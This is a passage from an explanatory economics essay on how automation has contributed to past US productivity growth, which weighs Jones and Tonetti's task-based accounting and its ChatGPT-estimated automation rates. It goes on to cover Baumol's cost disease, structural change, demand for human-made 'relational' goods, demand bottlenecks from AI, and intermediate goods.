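Easy substitution within cognitive work therefore makes the gain arrive sooner, but the ceiling still depends on the elasticity between cognitive work and everything else. Estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour don't measure this directly, because machines already do some cognitive work and people still do a lot of physical work. Humlum's estimate across broad groups of occupations is a closer match, but it comes from Danish firms that were adopting robots, which mostly automate physical tasks.

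## How much of past growth came from automating more tasks

Given a value for σ, economists can use the task model to estimate how much automation has contributed to past growth. Jones and Tonetti do this for the United States, with σ at 0.3. Their estimates range from none of the growth to almost all of it, depending on what counts as automation's contribution. The figures below come from their March 2026 draft, in which they caution that the numbers may change. The National Bureau of Economic Research published a newer version, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), as a working paper on 23 November.

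The accounting separates the model's three sources of productivity growth. On average, machines get better at their tasks at a rate of m a year and people get better at theirs at a rate of h. The third source, Z, grows at g_Z and includes better products, new varieties and changes in how well the economy allocates its resources.

### Why switching a task to machines adds nothing at first

In the earlier example of the scanner and the clerk, a form costs 50 cents by machine, and also 50 cents by hand if the clerk's wage is $15 an hour. A firm that switches at that point saves nothing at first. If scanners then improve by 5 percent a year and clerks by 0.5 percent, while the wage and the rental cost stay the same, after ten years a form costs 31 cents by machine and would have cost 48 cents by hand. The whole saving comes from scanners improving faster than clerks after the switch.

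Jones and Tonetti prove the same result for an entire economy. If productivity, wages and rental costs change smoothly, firms automate each task at the moment when labor and capital cost the same for that task, so in that sense automation contributes zero to TFP growth.

In the steady-automation model of Aghion and colleagues, machines never improve, so the whole gain from automating a task comes when machines take it over from workers. In reality, some of the gain probably comes then and some comes later, as the machines improve. If some machines were much cheaper than workers from the day they arrived, Jones and Tonetti's method counts that initial gain as faster improvement in machines.

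### The accounting equation

When automation is smooth, TFP growth is just an average of the improvements in machines and people, weighted by their shares of income, plus g_Z. Because the two shares add up to one, this becomes

$$\text{TFP growth} = \underbrace{(g_Z + h)}_{\text{baseline}} + s_K\,(m-h)$$

where s_K is the capital share. The baseline is how fast TFP would grow if machines improved only as fast as people. The other term is the boost from machines improving faster, and it applies only to the part of spending that goes to machines. If the baseline is zero, machines improve 4 points a year faster than people and the capital share is 0.35, TFP grows 1.4 percent a year.

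Official statistics give TFP growth and the capital share, which leaves two unknowns, the baseline and the machines' lead over people. To separate them, Jones and Tonetti use the growth of C, the measure of how much each unit of labour counts:

$$g_C = (g_Z + h) + \frac{x}{1-\sigma}$$

The last term is the effect of displaced workers crowding into fewer tasks. C can be calculated as output per unit of labour, adjusted for changes in the labour share, and it grew 2.3 percent a year in US private business. Jones and Tonetti put the automation rate, x, at 1.7 percent a year, so crowding accounts for 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4 points. That is slightly more than all of the growth in C, which leaves a baseline of −0.1 percent a year. For TFP to have grown by 1.2 percent despite this, machines must have improved 3.6 points a year faster than people.

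These two numbers are bounds, because the equation for C is exact only if newly automated tasks employ as many workers as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti assume that newly automated tasks employ at least that many. If ten tasks employ 100 workers and machines take over a task that employs 15 of them, automating a tenth of the tasks frees 15 percent of the workers, and the true crowding effect is larger than the equation gives. The baseline is therefore at most −0.1 percent, and the machines' lead is at least 3.6 points.

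The argument for this assumption is Moravec's paradox, that tasks people do badly tend to be easy for machines. When tasks are complements, those tasks also absorb the most labour. The assumption seems plausible, and Jones and Tonetti say that future work could test it, but the result depends on it. If newly automated tasks employed 30 percent fewer workers than average, the baseline would be 0.6 percent and the machines' lead only about 1.6 points.

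### The data and the results

The figures for private business come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and cover 1950 to 2023. The farming figures come from the Department of Agriculture and cover 1950 to 2021. Jones and Tonetti add figures for four industries, covering 1987 to 2017: computers and electronics, motor vehicles, retail trade, and publishing, which includes software.

No statistical agency records the automation rate, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it from the literature on each industry. They call the result a "heroic measurement". The tool listed tasks essential to each sector, then estimated, at roughly ten-year intervals, how far machines had taken over each one. The automated share is the equally weighted average of these estimates across all tasks. For private business it rises from 0.33 in 1950 to 0.55 in 1975, 0.72 in 2000 and 0.81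 in 2023.

| Sector | TFP growth (% a year) | Automation rate (%) | Baseline, at most (%) | Machines' lead over people, at least (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1.2 | 1.7 | −0.1 | 3.6 |
| Agriculture | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Computers | 12.8 | 4.2 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| Motor vehicles | 1.7 | 2.4 | −0.5 | 5.5 |
| Retail trade | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 8.5 |
| Software | 1.8 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 3.8 |

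Outside agriculture and computers, the baseline is close to zero or negative, which implies that people have hardly improved since 1950. This is partly a matter of definition, because the official figures already remove the effect of a better-educated workforce, and better tools count as better machines. Jones and Tonetti ask how much better a graduate today would be at inverting a matrix without a computer than a graduate in 1950, and the answer is probably not much.

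The retail figure deserves less weight than its size suggests, because the method divides by capital's share of the industry's income, which is only 0.2. An error of one point in the baseline therefore becomes an error of five points in the machines' lead. In the computer industry, baseline growth accounts for up to 9 of the 12.8 points of TFP growth, so even there most of the progress may have had little to do with machines replacing people.

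### Freezing automation in 1950

If switching a task to machines adds nothing by itself, automation's contribution comes from later improvements in the machines, and any estimate of it depends on how much of that improvement is credited to the switch. Jones and Tonetti compare this to asking how much growth comes from new firms. Apple and Google added very little to growth in their first year, but a great deal if everything they did afterwards counts as a result of their entry.

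Their own measure credits automation with the later gains. They imagine that from 1950 onward machines could do only the tasks they already did. Machines, people and Z all keep improving at their historical rates. The only thing that changes in the accounting equation is the capital share, so

lost TFP growth = (actual capital share − capital share with automation frozen) × machines' lead

In private business, the frozen capital share falls to practically zero by 2023, compared with an actual share of 42 percent. It falls because machines keep getting better at a fixed list of tasks, so those tasks take a shrinking share of spending, as claims pricing did in the insurance office. At σ = 0.3, a lead of 3.6 points a year reduces the ratio of capital's income to labour's income by about 8 percent a year. Even with no growth in capital per worker, that would have cut the capital share from 35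 percent to about 6 percent after 25 years and 0.1 percent by 2023. The actual share held up because machines kept taking over new tasks.

Once the share is near zero, better machines hardly matter, and TFP grows only at the baseline rate. The freeze removes at least 1.0 of the 1.2 points of annual TFP growth, or 87 percent using unrounded figures. With the freeze, TFP would have risen by at most about 12 percent between 1950 and 2023, instead of about 140 percent.

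The losses are smaller elsewhere. They are at least 57 percent of TFP growth in motor vehicles, 50 percent in retail and in software, 28 percent in agriculture and 20 percent in computers. For the four industries other than agriculture, the freeze starts in 1987, so the loss has less time to build up. Agriculture's freeze also starts in 1950, but its loss is smaller because capital earns about two thirds of farm income, so capital's share takes longer to collapse, and because the machines' lead is the smallest of the six.

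The freeze is an accounting exercise and doesn't describe what would actually have happened. Jones and Tonetti point out that research effort would presumably have shifted. If inventors had known that machines could never take over another task, many would have looked for ways to make people more productive, and the loss would have been smaller.

### How far the results depend on σ and the automation rate

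Jones and Tonetti's January draft used σ = 0.5 and the same automation rates. Its results for private business differ greatly from those in the March draft, which gives some idea of how fragile the numbers are. The table compares the two drafts.

| σ | Automation rate | Baseline, at most (%) | Machines' lead, at least (points) | TFP growth lost, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 0.4 | 2.2 | 57% |
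| 0.3 | 1.7% | −0.1 | 3.6 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 1.7% | −0.9 | 6.2 | 134% |
| 0.5 | half as high | 0.7 | 1.2 | 45% |
| 0.3 | half as high | 1.1 | 0.1 | a few percent |

A loss of 134 percent means that TFP would have fallen without further automation. However, Balsinde (2026) puts automation's contribution at "around half" in *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave in February. That estimate is closer to the industry results and to the case in the January draft that halves the automation rate.

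The most damaging case is the last row, where the automation rate is half what ChatGPT estimated and machines would have needed to improve only 0.1 points a year faster than people. The March draft leaves the lost growth blank for this case, so the figure in the table is calculated from the draft's formula. The draft's text describes the results for σ = 0.1, where the loss is still at least 57 percent, but gives no numbers for the halved rate.

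Halving the rate x affects the result more than lowering σ could, because the two enter the calculation mainly as x/(1 − σ). With x at 1.7 percent, this ratio is at least 1.7 points, even when tasks can't substitute for one another at all (σ = 0). With x halved and σ at 0.3, it is 1.2 points.

Since 0.1 is a lower bound, the machines' true lead could still be large in that case, but only if the newly automated tasks employ more workers than average, which nobody has measured. In the version of the model that Jones and Tonetti use for their forecasts, people are equally productive at all tasks, so the lower bound is also the estimate.

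There are also signs that the original automation rate is too high. At σ = 0.5, the baseline of −0.9 percent a year implies that people, or everything in the economy apart from machines, became about half as productive between 1950 and 2023. Using σ = 0.3 mostly removes this problem. Jones and Tonetti assume in their forecasts that people improve by 0.5 percent a year, so Z must have fallen by about 0.6 percent a year, or roughly a third since 1950. They suggest that the economy may have become worse at allocating its resources.

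A simpler explanation is that machines took over fewer tasks. If people improved by 0.5 percent a year and Z didn't change, the automation rate was about 1.3 percent. The machines' lead would then be about 1.8 points, half the published figure, and freezing automation would remove at most a little over half of TFP growth. Automation would still have been very important, but less so than the 87 percent figure implies.

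### Can a language model date automation?

The automation rate depends only on the share of people's 1950 tasks that machines have since taken over. According to ChatGPT, people's share of all tasks fell from 67 to 19 percent, so machines took over about 72 percent of the tasks people did in 1950. Halving the automation rate lowers this figure to 47 percent and leaves machines doing 64 percent of all tasks today instead of 81 percent. If machines took over less than about 45 percent of people's 1950 tasks, the calculation no longer shows that machines improved faster than people. It is hard to tell from general knowledge whether 72 or 47 percent is closer to the truth, and most of the result depends on this.

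In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti call their use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. In slides from the same month, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), they promise to do better soon. The slides describe ChatGPT's role as that of a world-class specialist historian and mention Google's Gemini as a check, but the March draft reports no comparison between the two.

The printed instructions are sensible in many ways. Every task had to be one that people could do in principle and that existed both in 1950 and today. The model had to use empirical sources about the industry and ignore economists' growth models, which might have supplied the answer. It could also mark a task as partly automated.

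Other parts are rougher. The instructions for motor vehicles ask the model to consider what fraction of *farms* had automated each task, apparently a leftover from the agricultural version. They also tell it not to neglect tasks that are fully mechanised now, such as exterior painting. That guards against forgetting old work, but a list with many such tasks makes automation look faster. (The instructions do ask for management tasks as well, which pulls the other way.)

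The measured share of automated tasks also depends on how the model divides up work. If it lists "manage the factory" as one task and splits assembly into twenty, machines will seem to have taken over a larger share than if it had split management into twenty. Weighting tasks equally is correct in the theory, where tasks are well-defined units, but an actual list of tasks has no natural unit.

Some errors would matter less. ChatGPT might date every task ten years too early, for example, because written sources record a machine's invention better than its spread. If automation proceeds at a steady rate, this error leaves the measured rate unchanged. ChatGPT's figures imply a fairly steady rate of about 1.6 percent a year before 1975, 1.9 percent from then until 2000, and 1.7 percent since. This is close to the constant rate that balanced growth requires in Aghion and colleagues' model. It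 would be strong support for their model if the dates came from archives, but a language model asked to fill in a column of percentages may simply produce a smooth series.

Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times and calculate standard errors. These will measure how much the answers vary between runs, but not any bias that all the runs share. Using a second language model would help only a little, since it was probably trained on many of the same texts.

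Some of the evidence for automation doesn't involve ChatGPT. Official data on output and income shares imply that B, which measures how much each unit of capital counts, fell by 1.0 percent a year in private business, in line with Young's finding. Automation's capital-depleting effect would explain this decline. But if neither machines nor Z got worse, an automation rate of only about 0.4 percent a year would be enough to produce it at σ = 0.3. The official data therefore support the claim that automation happened, but provide little evidence on whether machines improved much faster than people.

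Other estimates of how fast machines improve disagree. Jones and Tonetti report that Benjamin Jones and Liu found little growth since 1960 in machines' productivity at given tasks in manufacturing. That estimate assumes that automation and better machines are the only sources of growth, with no improvement in people or in Z. Julieta Caunedo and Elisa Keller instead measured the improvement in machines from the falling price of equipment relative to other goods, and concluded that better machines were the main reason workers left farming. Equipment prices are an imperfect measure, but statisticians collect them every year, so researchers can use them to check estimates of machine improvement without guessing when each task was automated.

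## How spending moves toward goods that are hard to automate

About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900, and less than 2 percent do now. Yet Imas points out in *What will be scarce?* that Americans eat more than they did then. Better machines freed these workers from farming. They went into factories and later into services, instead of growing still more food, because consumers spent the savings mostly on other things. Food became cheaper relative to other goods and people became richer, and either change alone would have cut food's share of spending.

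Economists call shifts in spending between sectors structural change. These shifts affect growth because a country's growth rate is roughly the average of productivity growth in its sectors, weighted by spending. If people spend more of their income on haircuts and nursing, where productivity grows slowly, the country's growth rate falls even if productivity growth hasn't slowed in any sector.

### Baumol's two sectors

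Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, divided the economy into a stagnant sector, where output per worker is constant, and a progressive one, where it grows at a rate r. Labour is the only input:

$$Y_1 = aL_1, \qquad Y_2 = bL_2e^{rt}$$

A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of musicians' time, and playing it faster would spoil the performance. Musicians could take other jobs, so their wages have to keep up with wages in the progressive sector, where productivity grows steadily. If all wages and the productivity of air conditioner makers rise at the rate r, the cost of an air conditioner stays constant, but the cost of the concert keeps rising at the rate r. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

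Demand determines what happens next. If people spend a constant share of their income on each sector (σ = 1), no labour moves, and stagnant output shrinks relative to progressive output. Baumol expected some activities to dwindle in this way and gave stately houses and hand-worked furniture as examples. But if people keep buying the two in fixed proportions, the stagnant sector needs ever more workers, and total output grows at the rate

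$$\frac{r}{1+Ke^{rt}}$$

where K is the initial number of stagnant workers for each progressive one. With r at 2 percent and workers evenly divided at the start, growth is 1 percent a year at first, 0.54 percent after 50 years and 0.24 percent after a century. It goes to zero in the end.

Setting σ = 0 would give fixed proportions, though Baumol noted that rising incomes could have the same effect if richer people want more of the stagnant good. The 1967 paper therefore already contains both forces but doesn't separate them.

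Baumol also thought that technology, not historical accident, determined which group an activity belonged to. Labour is only a means of making an air conditioner, whereas a teacher's time is a large part of what a pupil receives. This distinction fits retailing less well, another of Baumol's examples, which the paper treats as stagnant despite supermarkets and self-service. In Jones and Tonetti's figures, retail TFP has since grown faster than the average for private business. Decades of stagnation in a sector therefore don't rule out faster productivity growth with AI.

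### A worked example with prices alone

Most goods lie between Baumol's two cases. Suppose consumers initially split their spending equally between two goods, and productivity grows 10 percent a year in the fast sector and 0.5 percent in the slow one. Suppose also that σ, which here measures how readily consumers switch between goods, is 0.5. This σ need not equal the σ between a firm's tasks.

The slow good's relative price rises by 9.5 percent a year, the difference between the two productivity growth rates. With an elasticity of substitution σ of 0.5, its relative quantity falls by half as much, so spending on it relative to the fast good rises by about 4.75 percent a year. The slow good's share of spending rises from 50 percent to 72 percent after 20 years and 87 percent after 40. Aggregate growth is the average of the two productivity growth rates, weighted by spending shares. It falls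 from 5.25 percent to about 3.2 percent after 20 years and 1.7 percent after 40.

After 40 years, people consume 14 times as much of the fast good as at the start, but only about twice as much of the slow good. Most of that doubling comes from a 74 percent rise in the number of workers making the slow good. Growth eventually settles at 0.5 percent a year, even though the fast sector never slows down.

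### When growth stays balanced anyway

US growth has been fairly steady while labour moved out of farming and manufacturing, which looks hard to square with this example. Ngai and Pissarides (2004), in *Structural Change in a Multi-Sector Model of Growth*, published in its final form in 2007, found conditions under which the two go together. Their model has any number of consumer goods, and one sector, which they label manufacturing, also makes all the capital. Every sector combines capital and labour in the same way, with the same capital share α, and they differ only in productivity growth. If sector i's productivity grows at the rate γᵢ, the number of workers in sector i relative to sector j grows at the rate

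$$(1-\sigma)(\gamma_j-\gamma_i)$$

With σ below 1, labour moves toward sectors with slower productivity growth. In the limit, only the slowest sector and the sector that makes capital goods employ a noticeable share of workers. A sector with intermediate productivity growth can first gain workers from faster sectors and then lose them to slower ones. This pattern fits manufacturing employment, which rose and then fell in all 16 rich countries that the economic historian Angus Maddison studied.

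Output, consumption and capital nevertheless all grow at the constant rate γ_m/(1 − α), where γ_m is productivity growth in manufacturing. This requires logarithmic preferences over time, because the interest rate measured in consumer goods keeps falling while labour moves between sectors. With these preferences, people consume the same fraction of their wealth whatever the interest rate, so the saving rate stays constant. Ngai and Pissarides show that with other preferences, growth departs only slightly from a constant rate.

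They attribute the difference from Baumol's result to his leaving out capital, but the constant growth rate also depends on measuring everything in manufactured goods. Suppose that α is one third and manufacturing productivity grows 2 percent a year, so output measured in manufactured goods grows 3 percent a year forever. Consumption then grows by 1 percent a year from capital accumulation, plus the average productivity growth of consumer goods. If spending shifts so that this average falls from 1.5 to 0.5 percent, consumption growth falls from 2.5 to 1.5 percent.

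Capital accumulation keeps growth above zero, because even a sector without technical progress gets more machines per worker, but consumption growth still slows. Ngai and Pissarides acknowledge that growth is constant only in some units. They find that the choice of units makes no visible difference to US data since 1929, because sector shares have changed slowly. It would make a large difference if AI raised productivity in some sectors by 10 percent a year. In the worked example, output measured in units of the good with fast productivity growth grows 10 percent a year forever.

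The protection that capital gives also depends on every sector using machines equally, and a horn quintet uses fewer than most. Daron Acemoglu and Veronica Guerrieri studied such differences in 2008. *Capital-Labor Substitution, Structural Change and Growth* summarises their contribution as explaining structural change by differences in how much capital each sector uses. Suppose the capital share is 0.5 in one sector and 0.2 in another, and capital per worker grows 3 percent a year. Even if productivity grows equally fast in both, the second sector's relative price rises by 0.9 percent a year. With σ below 1, spending and labour then move toward that sector.

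Growth is unbalanced while spending shifts, although the economy can approach a constant growth rate in the long run. Automated sectors use a lot of capital and often have fast technical progress, so the effects of capital intensity and technical progress would usually work in the same direction. If the slowest sector uses no capital, capital accumulation's contribution to growth disappears as that sector comes to dominate the economy, and Baumol's gloomier result holds again.

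### When richer people want different things

Price changes alone do not explain the observed shift toward services. In the worked example, spending on the slow good rises relative to spending on the fast good, but the relative quantity of the slow good falls by about 85 percent. Whenever σ is below 1 and only prices change, relative spending and relative quantity move in opposite directions. In actual data they tend to move together, and services have gained on goods in both. Mestieri points out in the lecture slides *Structural Transformation* that none of the price-based theories can account for this.

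Rising income can change the shares of spending that go to different goods, even when prices stay the same. Demand is called nonhomothetic when this happens, and homothetic when people who become twice as rich buy twice as much of everything. Food is the classic example of nonhomothetic demand, since a household whose income doubles does not eat twice as much. Older models captured this by assuming that everybody needs a minimum quantity of food, but that minimum stops mattering once people are rich, so the income effects in those models faded away.

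Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, used a version of the CES formula in which they don't fade:

$$\sum_i \Omega_i^{\frac{1}{\sigma}}\left(\frac{C_i}{C^{\varepsilon_i}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} = 1$$

Cᵢ is the quantity of good i that a household consumes, and Ωᵢ is a weight that reflects its tastes. C is an index of its overall living standard. The new term is εᵢ, which sets how quickly the amount of good i that a household wants grows as its living standard rises. If every εᵢ equals 1, the formula is the ordinary CES. The equation defines C only indirectly, since C appears inside every term, but the spending that it implies is simple. If ωᵢ is good i's share of spending and pᵢ its price, then

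$$\log\frac{\omega_i}{\omega_j} = (1-\sigma)\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} + (1-\sigma)(\varepsilon_i-\varepsilon_j)\log C + \text{constant}$$

The first term on the right is the price effect from the worked example, and the second is the income effect. When σ is below 1, the income effect moves spending toward goods with a high ε, and it is equally strong for rich and poor people.

The income elasticity of a good is the percentage by which people buy more of it when their income rises by 1 percent and prices stay the same. In this model it equals

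$$\eta_i = \sigma + (1-\sigma)\frac{\varepsilon_i}{\bar\varepsilon}$$

where ε̄ is the average of the εs, weighted by spending. A good with an elasticity above 1 is a luxury. Since ε̄ rises as people shift their spending, a good can be a luxury in a poor country and a necessity in a rich one. For manufactured goods in 2000, Comin and colleagues get an elasticity of 1.15 in Tanzania and 0.95 in the Netherlands.

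### How much of the shift comes from income

They estimate the model separately on two datasets. The first, the US Consumer Expenditure Survey for 1999–2010, records what urban households bought each quarter. The second covers employment, prices and consumption in 39 countries after the Second World War, from Ghana to the United States, with an average of 42 years of data per country. In both estimations, they set ε for manufactured goods to 1.

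| | US households | 39 countries |
|---|---|---|
| σ between the three sectors | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| ε for food or farming | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| ε for services | 1.65 | 1.17 |
| Income elasticity of food or farming | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Income elasticity of manufactured goods | 0.83 | 1.03 |
| Income elasticity of services | 1.20 | 1.14 |

The elasticity of substitution is below 1 in both datasets, and richer people favour services. Estimates are similar for US households above and below the median income, which supports the assumption that income effects persist. Data from Indian households, whose incomes are far lower, also support it.

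Comin and colleagues then use the cross-country estimates to separate the effects of income and prices on the movement of workers within countries. Income accounts for more than 73 percent of the movement the model predicts. *Structural change and the Kaldor facts in a growth model* (Boppart, 2011) found that income and prices contributed roughly equally. It looked at goods and services in the United States and used a different demand system, in which income and price effects are linked.

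The choice of sectors probably also explains part of the gap. In the cross-country estimates, ε is almost zero for farming, so income effects are very large when a country moves out of agriculture. They are much weaker between manufacturing and services, where the 95 percent range for services' ε is 1.07 to 1.60. Suppose living standards rise 2 percent a year and the price of services relative to manufactured goods rises 1.5 percent a year. Income would then explain about 40 percent of the shift from goods to services with the US household estimates, and about 20 percent with the cross-country ones.

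Imas uses the overall figure, which the essay gives as over 75 percent, to argue that income will also be the main influence as AI makes other goods cheaper. For rich countries, where hardly anyone farms, an income contribution of half or less seems a better guess.

### Putting the two forces together

Suppose that richer consumers in the worked example favour the slow good, with an ε of 1.65 for the slow good and 1 for the fast one. The difference between these values matches the one between services and manufactured goods among US households. At the start, a 1 percent rise in income makes people buy 1.12 percent more of the slow good and 0.88 percent more of the fast one. The table shows the slow good's share of spending and, in brackets, aggregate growth. In the last column, richer consumers favour the fast good instead.

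| Years from the start | Income has no effect on shares | Richer people favour the slow good | Richer people favour the fast good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% (5.25%) | 50% (5.25%) | 50% (5.25%) |
| 20 | 72% (3.2%) | 76% (2.8%) | 67% (3.6%) |
| 40 | 87% (1.7%) | 90% (1.5%) | 82% (2.2%) |

Growth falls to 3 percent after 22 years if income has no effect on spending shares, after 18 years if richer people favour the slow good, and after 28 years if they favour the fast one. Income effects of a realistic size shift the slowdown by several years, but with such a large productivity gap they don't prevent it.

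For spending to move toward the fast good at all, the income effect has to be stronger than the price effect:

$$(\eta_{fast}-\eta_{slow})\times g_Y > (1-\sigma)(\gamma_{fast}-\gamma_{slow})$$

With growth at 5.25 percent and a productivity gap of 9.5 points, the fast good's income elasticity would have to exceed the slow good's by about 0.9. Among US households, the difference in income elasticity between services and food is only 0.83.

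A reversal is much easier when the productivity gap is small. In a simplified version of Comin and colleagues' long-run result, which leaves out capital and assumes σ is below 1, the sector with the lowest γ/ε eventually takes nearly all spending. A good can therefore come to dominate spending because its productivity grows slowly (low γ) or because people want much more of it as they get richer (high ε).

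Suppose AI made productivity grow by 3 percent a year in services and 2 percent in manufacturing. Price effects alone would move spending toward manufactured goods and lower growth to 2 percent. But with the US household estimates, the ratio is 3/1.65, or about 1.8, for services and 2 for manufactured goods. Spending therefore moves toward services, which have the lower ratio, and growth rises toward 3 percent. With the cross-country estimates, the ratio for services is about 2.6, so spending moves toward manufactured goods.

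Rising incomes have historically shifted spending toward sectors with slow productivity growth. This pattern might not continue if AI mainly improves what people already want more of as they get richer, such as medical advice or entertainment. Foerster and Hornstein (2025) forecast that structural change in the United States will continue over the next two decades, but more slowly. Such forecasts extend past trends, so they would miss a change in which sectors have slow productivity growth.

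Three broad sectors are also too coarse to show whether spending moves toward goods that are hard to automate. The "services" that US households buy in these data include rent, utilities and television subscriptions along with restaurant meals and health care. AI could automate some of these almost completely and leave others to people. The effect on growth depends on whether rising incomes shift spending toward the services that people still provide.

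### Goods that people value because a person made them

In an interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast, Imas defined a "relational sector" of goods and services where a human's involvement is part of the value. It includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality, as well as live music and handmade pottery. Imas estimates that nearly 50 million people in the United States do such work. Imas's essay opens with the example of Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided that this was a mistake and hired more baristas.

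Technical progress can't automate the relational sector, because a perfect robot therapist would be a different product from a human one. If AI makes everything else cheap, spending moves toward human work because relational goods become relatively expensive and richer people want more of them. Imas says that labour's share of total income may still fall, but claims that the relational sector will employ many people and keep labour a substantial part of the economy.

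Imas expects a high income elasticity on the grounds that people want things partly because others can't have them. This desire is comparative, so getting richer doesn't satisfy it. In experiments by Imas and Kristof Madarasz, participants would pay about twice as much for the same product when they learned that a random group of people couldn't get it. In later work by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid 44 percent more for a human-made art print when it was the only copy rather than one of many, but only 21 percent more for an AI-generated one.

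These results show that people value exclusivity, but less when AI is involved. They don't measure income elasticity, which would require comparing people at different incomes. They also fit art better than nursing, since patients presumably don't value a nurse more because other patients go without one. For evidence of the income effect, Imas uses spending surveys. In 2022, the richest fifth of US households spent 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and the ratio was much larger for in-person dining, entertainment and education. Imas also cites Joachim Hubmer's finding that richer US households spend relatively more on labour-intensive goods.

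Hubmer found that labour's share of US income has fallen even though rising incomes favoured labour-intensive goods, because technology kept making capital more useful. In the Forethought essay *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Philip Trammell uses this finding as his main argument against a lasting human share of income.

Trammell first shows how strong the argument for human work could be. Suppose people get satisfaction from machine-made goods K and human work L according to

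$$u = 10(1-e^{-K}) + (1-e^{-L})$$

Machine-made goods can provide ten times as much satisfaction as human work ever could, but people gradually get enough of them. With L fixed at 1, human work accounts for about 12 percent of spending when K is 2, 52 percent when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10. If K grew 30 percent a year, it would contribute 14 percentage points to consumption growth when it reached 5, but only 0.4 points when it reached 10, a little over two years later. A mild taste for human work is therefore enough to slow growth severely if the set of machine-made goods never changes.

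But the list of goods changes as people invent new ones. In Trammell's example, an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and spend nearly everything on songs. After a thousand years of growth, almost nobody sings for a living, because people invented cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace. In the United States, wages in arts, entertainment and recreation are less than 0.6 percent of GDP. In the formula, new goods raise the number 10, and AI that does research could raise it faster.

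Human work also takes up its customers' time. An evening at a concert is an evening not spent on something else, and if the alternatives become good enough, people might not go even if the concert were free. (This is also why someone who prefers a driverless taxi would gain nothing from a free ride with a human driver.)

Imas replies that craft work declined while most people were still too poor to turn down cheaper machine-made goods, so this decline is weak evidence of what they will want once those goods cost almost nothing. In the comments, Trammell objects to predicting the future from what the rich buy today. Trammell argues that the rich have spent relatively more on performers since the Dark Ages, yet performers still get almost nothing even though everyone has become hundreds of times richer.

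Trammell's objection seems right for performers but less convincing for teaching and care, which did grow over that time. But they grew largely because only people could do them, so we can't tell from that growth how much customers would pay for a human once a machine could do the job equally well. A market where people can already choose between the two, such as tutoring or therapy, would be a better test than billionaires' spending.

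If AI keeps creating new machine-made products that people want, the fast sector keeps its share of spending, and the slowdown in the worked example comes later or not at all. Neither the ordinary CES nor the version that Comin and colleagues use includes this effect, because both have a fixed list of goods.

### Demand in forecasts of AI growth

Some recent work treats consumer demand as one of the main limits on growth from AI. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, list five conditions that would all have to hold for very fast growth in the next 10 to 15 years. One is that people keep spending heavily on whatever gets automated. That condition fails if they want relational goods, or other goods that machines can't yet make from start to finish.

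In the Bennett School of Public Policy post *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle expects AI's share of the economy to fall as AI gets cheaper, as happened with earlier technologies. People had to work three hours to buy an hour of good reading light in the mid-19th century, but less than half a second in the late 20th. Electricity generation is now about 2 percent of UK GDP, and printing 0.5 percent. Coyle predicts that value will move to human relationships.

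Electricity raised productivity in nearly every other industry, so its small share doesn't show that it held growth back. AI's share could stay high for a long time, as capital's share has in the United States, if AI keeps taking over new kinds of work.

Trammell also points out that most growth models assume one unit of output can become either one unit of consumption or one unit of capital. If robots can build robots without any human work, the capital stock can grow very fast even while a taste for human services holds back consumption. The same split appears in Ngai and Pissarides' model, where output measured in capital goods keeps growing steadily as consumption growth slows. GDP counts both consumption and investment, so it could grow quickly for a while, with investment a rising share of it.

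### When too few people buy the output

Such a rise in investment could itself limit growth, according to *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a working paper published in October by the Bank for International Settlements, an international institution that serves central banks. In this account, large-scale automation raises investment's share of output, which leaves a smaller consumer market and reduces what firms can earn from further AI innovation.

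Suppose an economy produces 100 and invests 20, so consumers buy 80. Automation then doubles output to 200, but investment rises to 60 percent of output, or 120, so consumers still buy 80. An innovation that earns 1 percent of consumer spending brings in 0.8 in both cases. If the next task costs more to automate than the last, firms may decide not to automate it.

BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) describes this scenario with a task-based growth model that has two kinds of household, one of which spends more of each extra dollar than the other. Firms stop automating because they foresee that the market will shrink, so productivity stalls even though the technology could go further. Unlike Baumol's limit, this one would exist even if machines could make everything.

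The argument depends on innovators earning their returns mainly from consumers. Firms that build data centres and robots also buy software, chips and designs, and an AI company can earn a great deal by selling to them. Their demand could therefore replace consumer demand for some time. This couldn't last forever if all investment is ultimately meant to produce something people will buy, but Trammell suggests that some owners may want to accumulate wealth for its own sake.

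In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas considers what happens if displaced workers lose their incomes while the owners of capital already have all they want. Imas concludes that output probably won't shrink, because this would require extreme assumptions, but that weak demand could push growth toward the low end of current forecasts. In the later essay, Imas adds that spending on human services would ease the shortage of demand, since it gives the rich something more to buy and pays wages to people who then buy machine-made goods. However, every worker it employs is in a sector where productivity hardly grows.

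## How a small input can hold back a whole production network

Firms sell part of what they produce to other firms. A bakery buys flour, a mill buys wheat, and both buy electricity. Economists call inputs like these, which are used up in production, intermediate goods. Jones (2010), in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, found that in 35 countries around 2000, they averaged 53 percent of gross output, which counts everything firms produce, including what they sell to one another. A shortage of one cheap intermediate good can therefore hold back industries many times larger than the one that makes it.

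### Domar weights and Hulten's theorem

Suppose a farm sells wheat to a mill for $20, the mill sells flour to a bakery for $40, and the bakery sells bread to consumers for $100. GDP counts only goods that reach final buyers, so it is $100. An industry's Domar weight is its sales divided by GDP, so the weights are 0.2 for the farm, 0.4 for the mill and 1 for the bakery. They add up to 1.6 because the value of the wheat is included in all three industries' sales.

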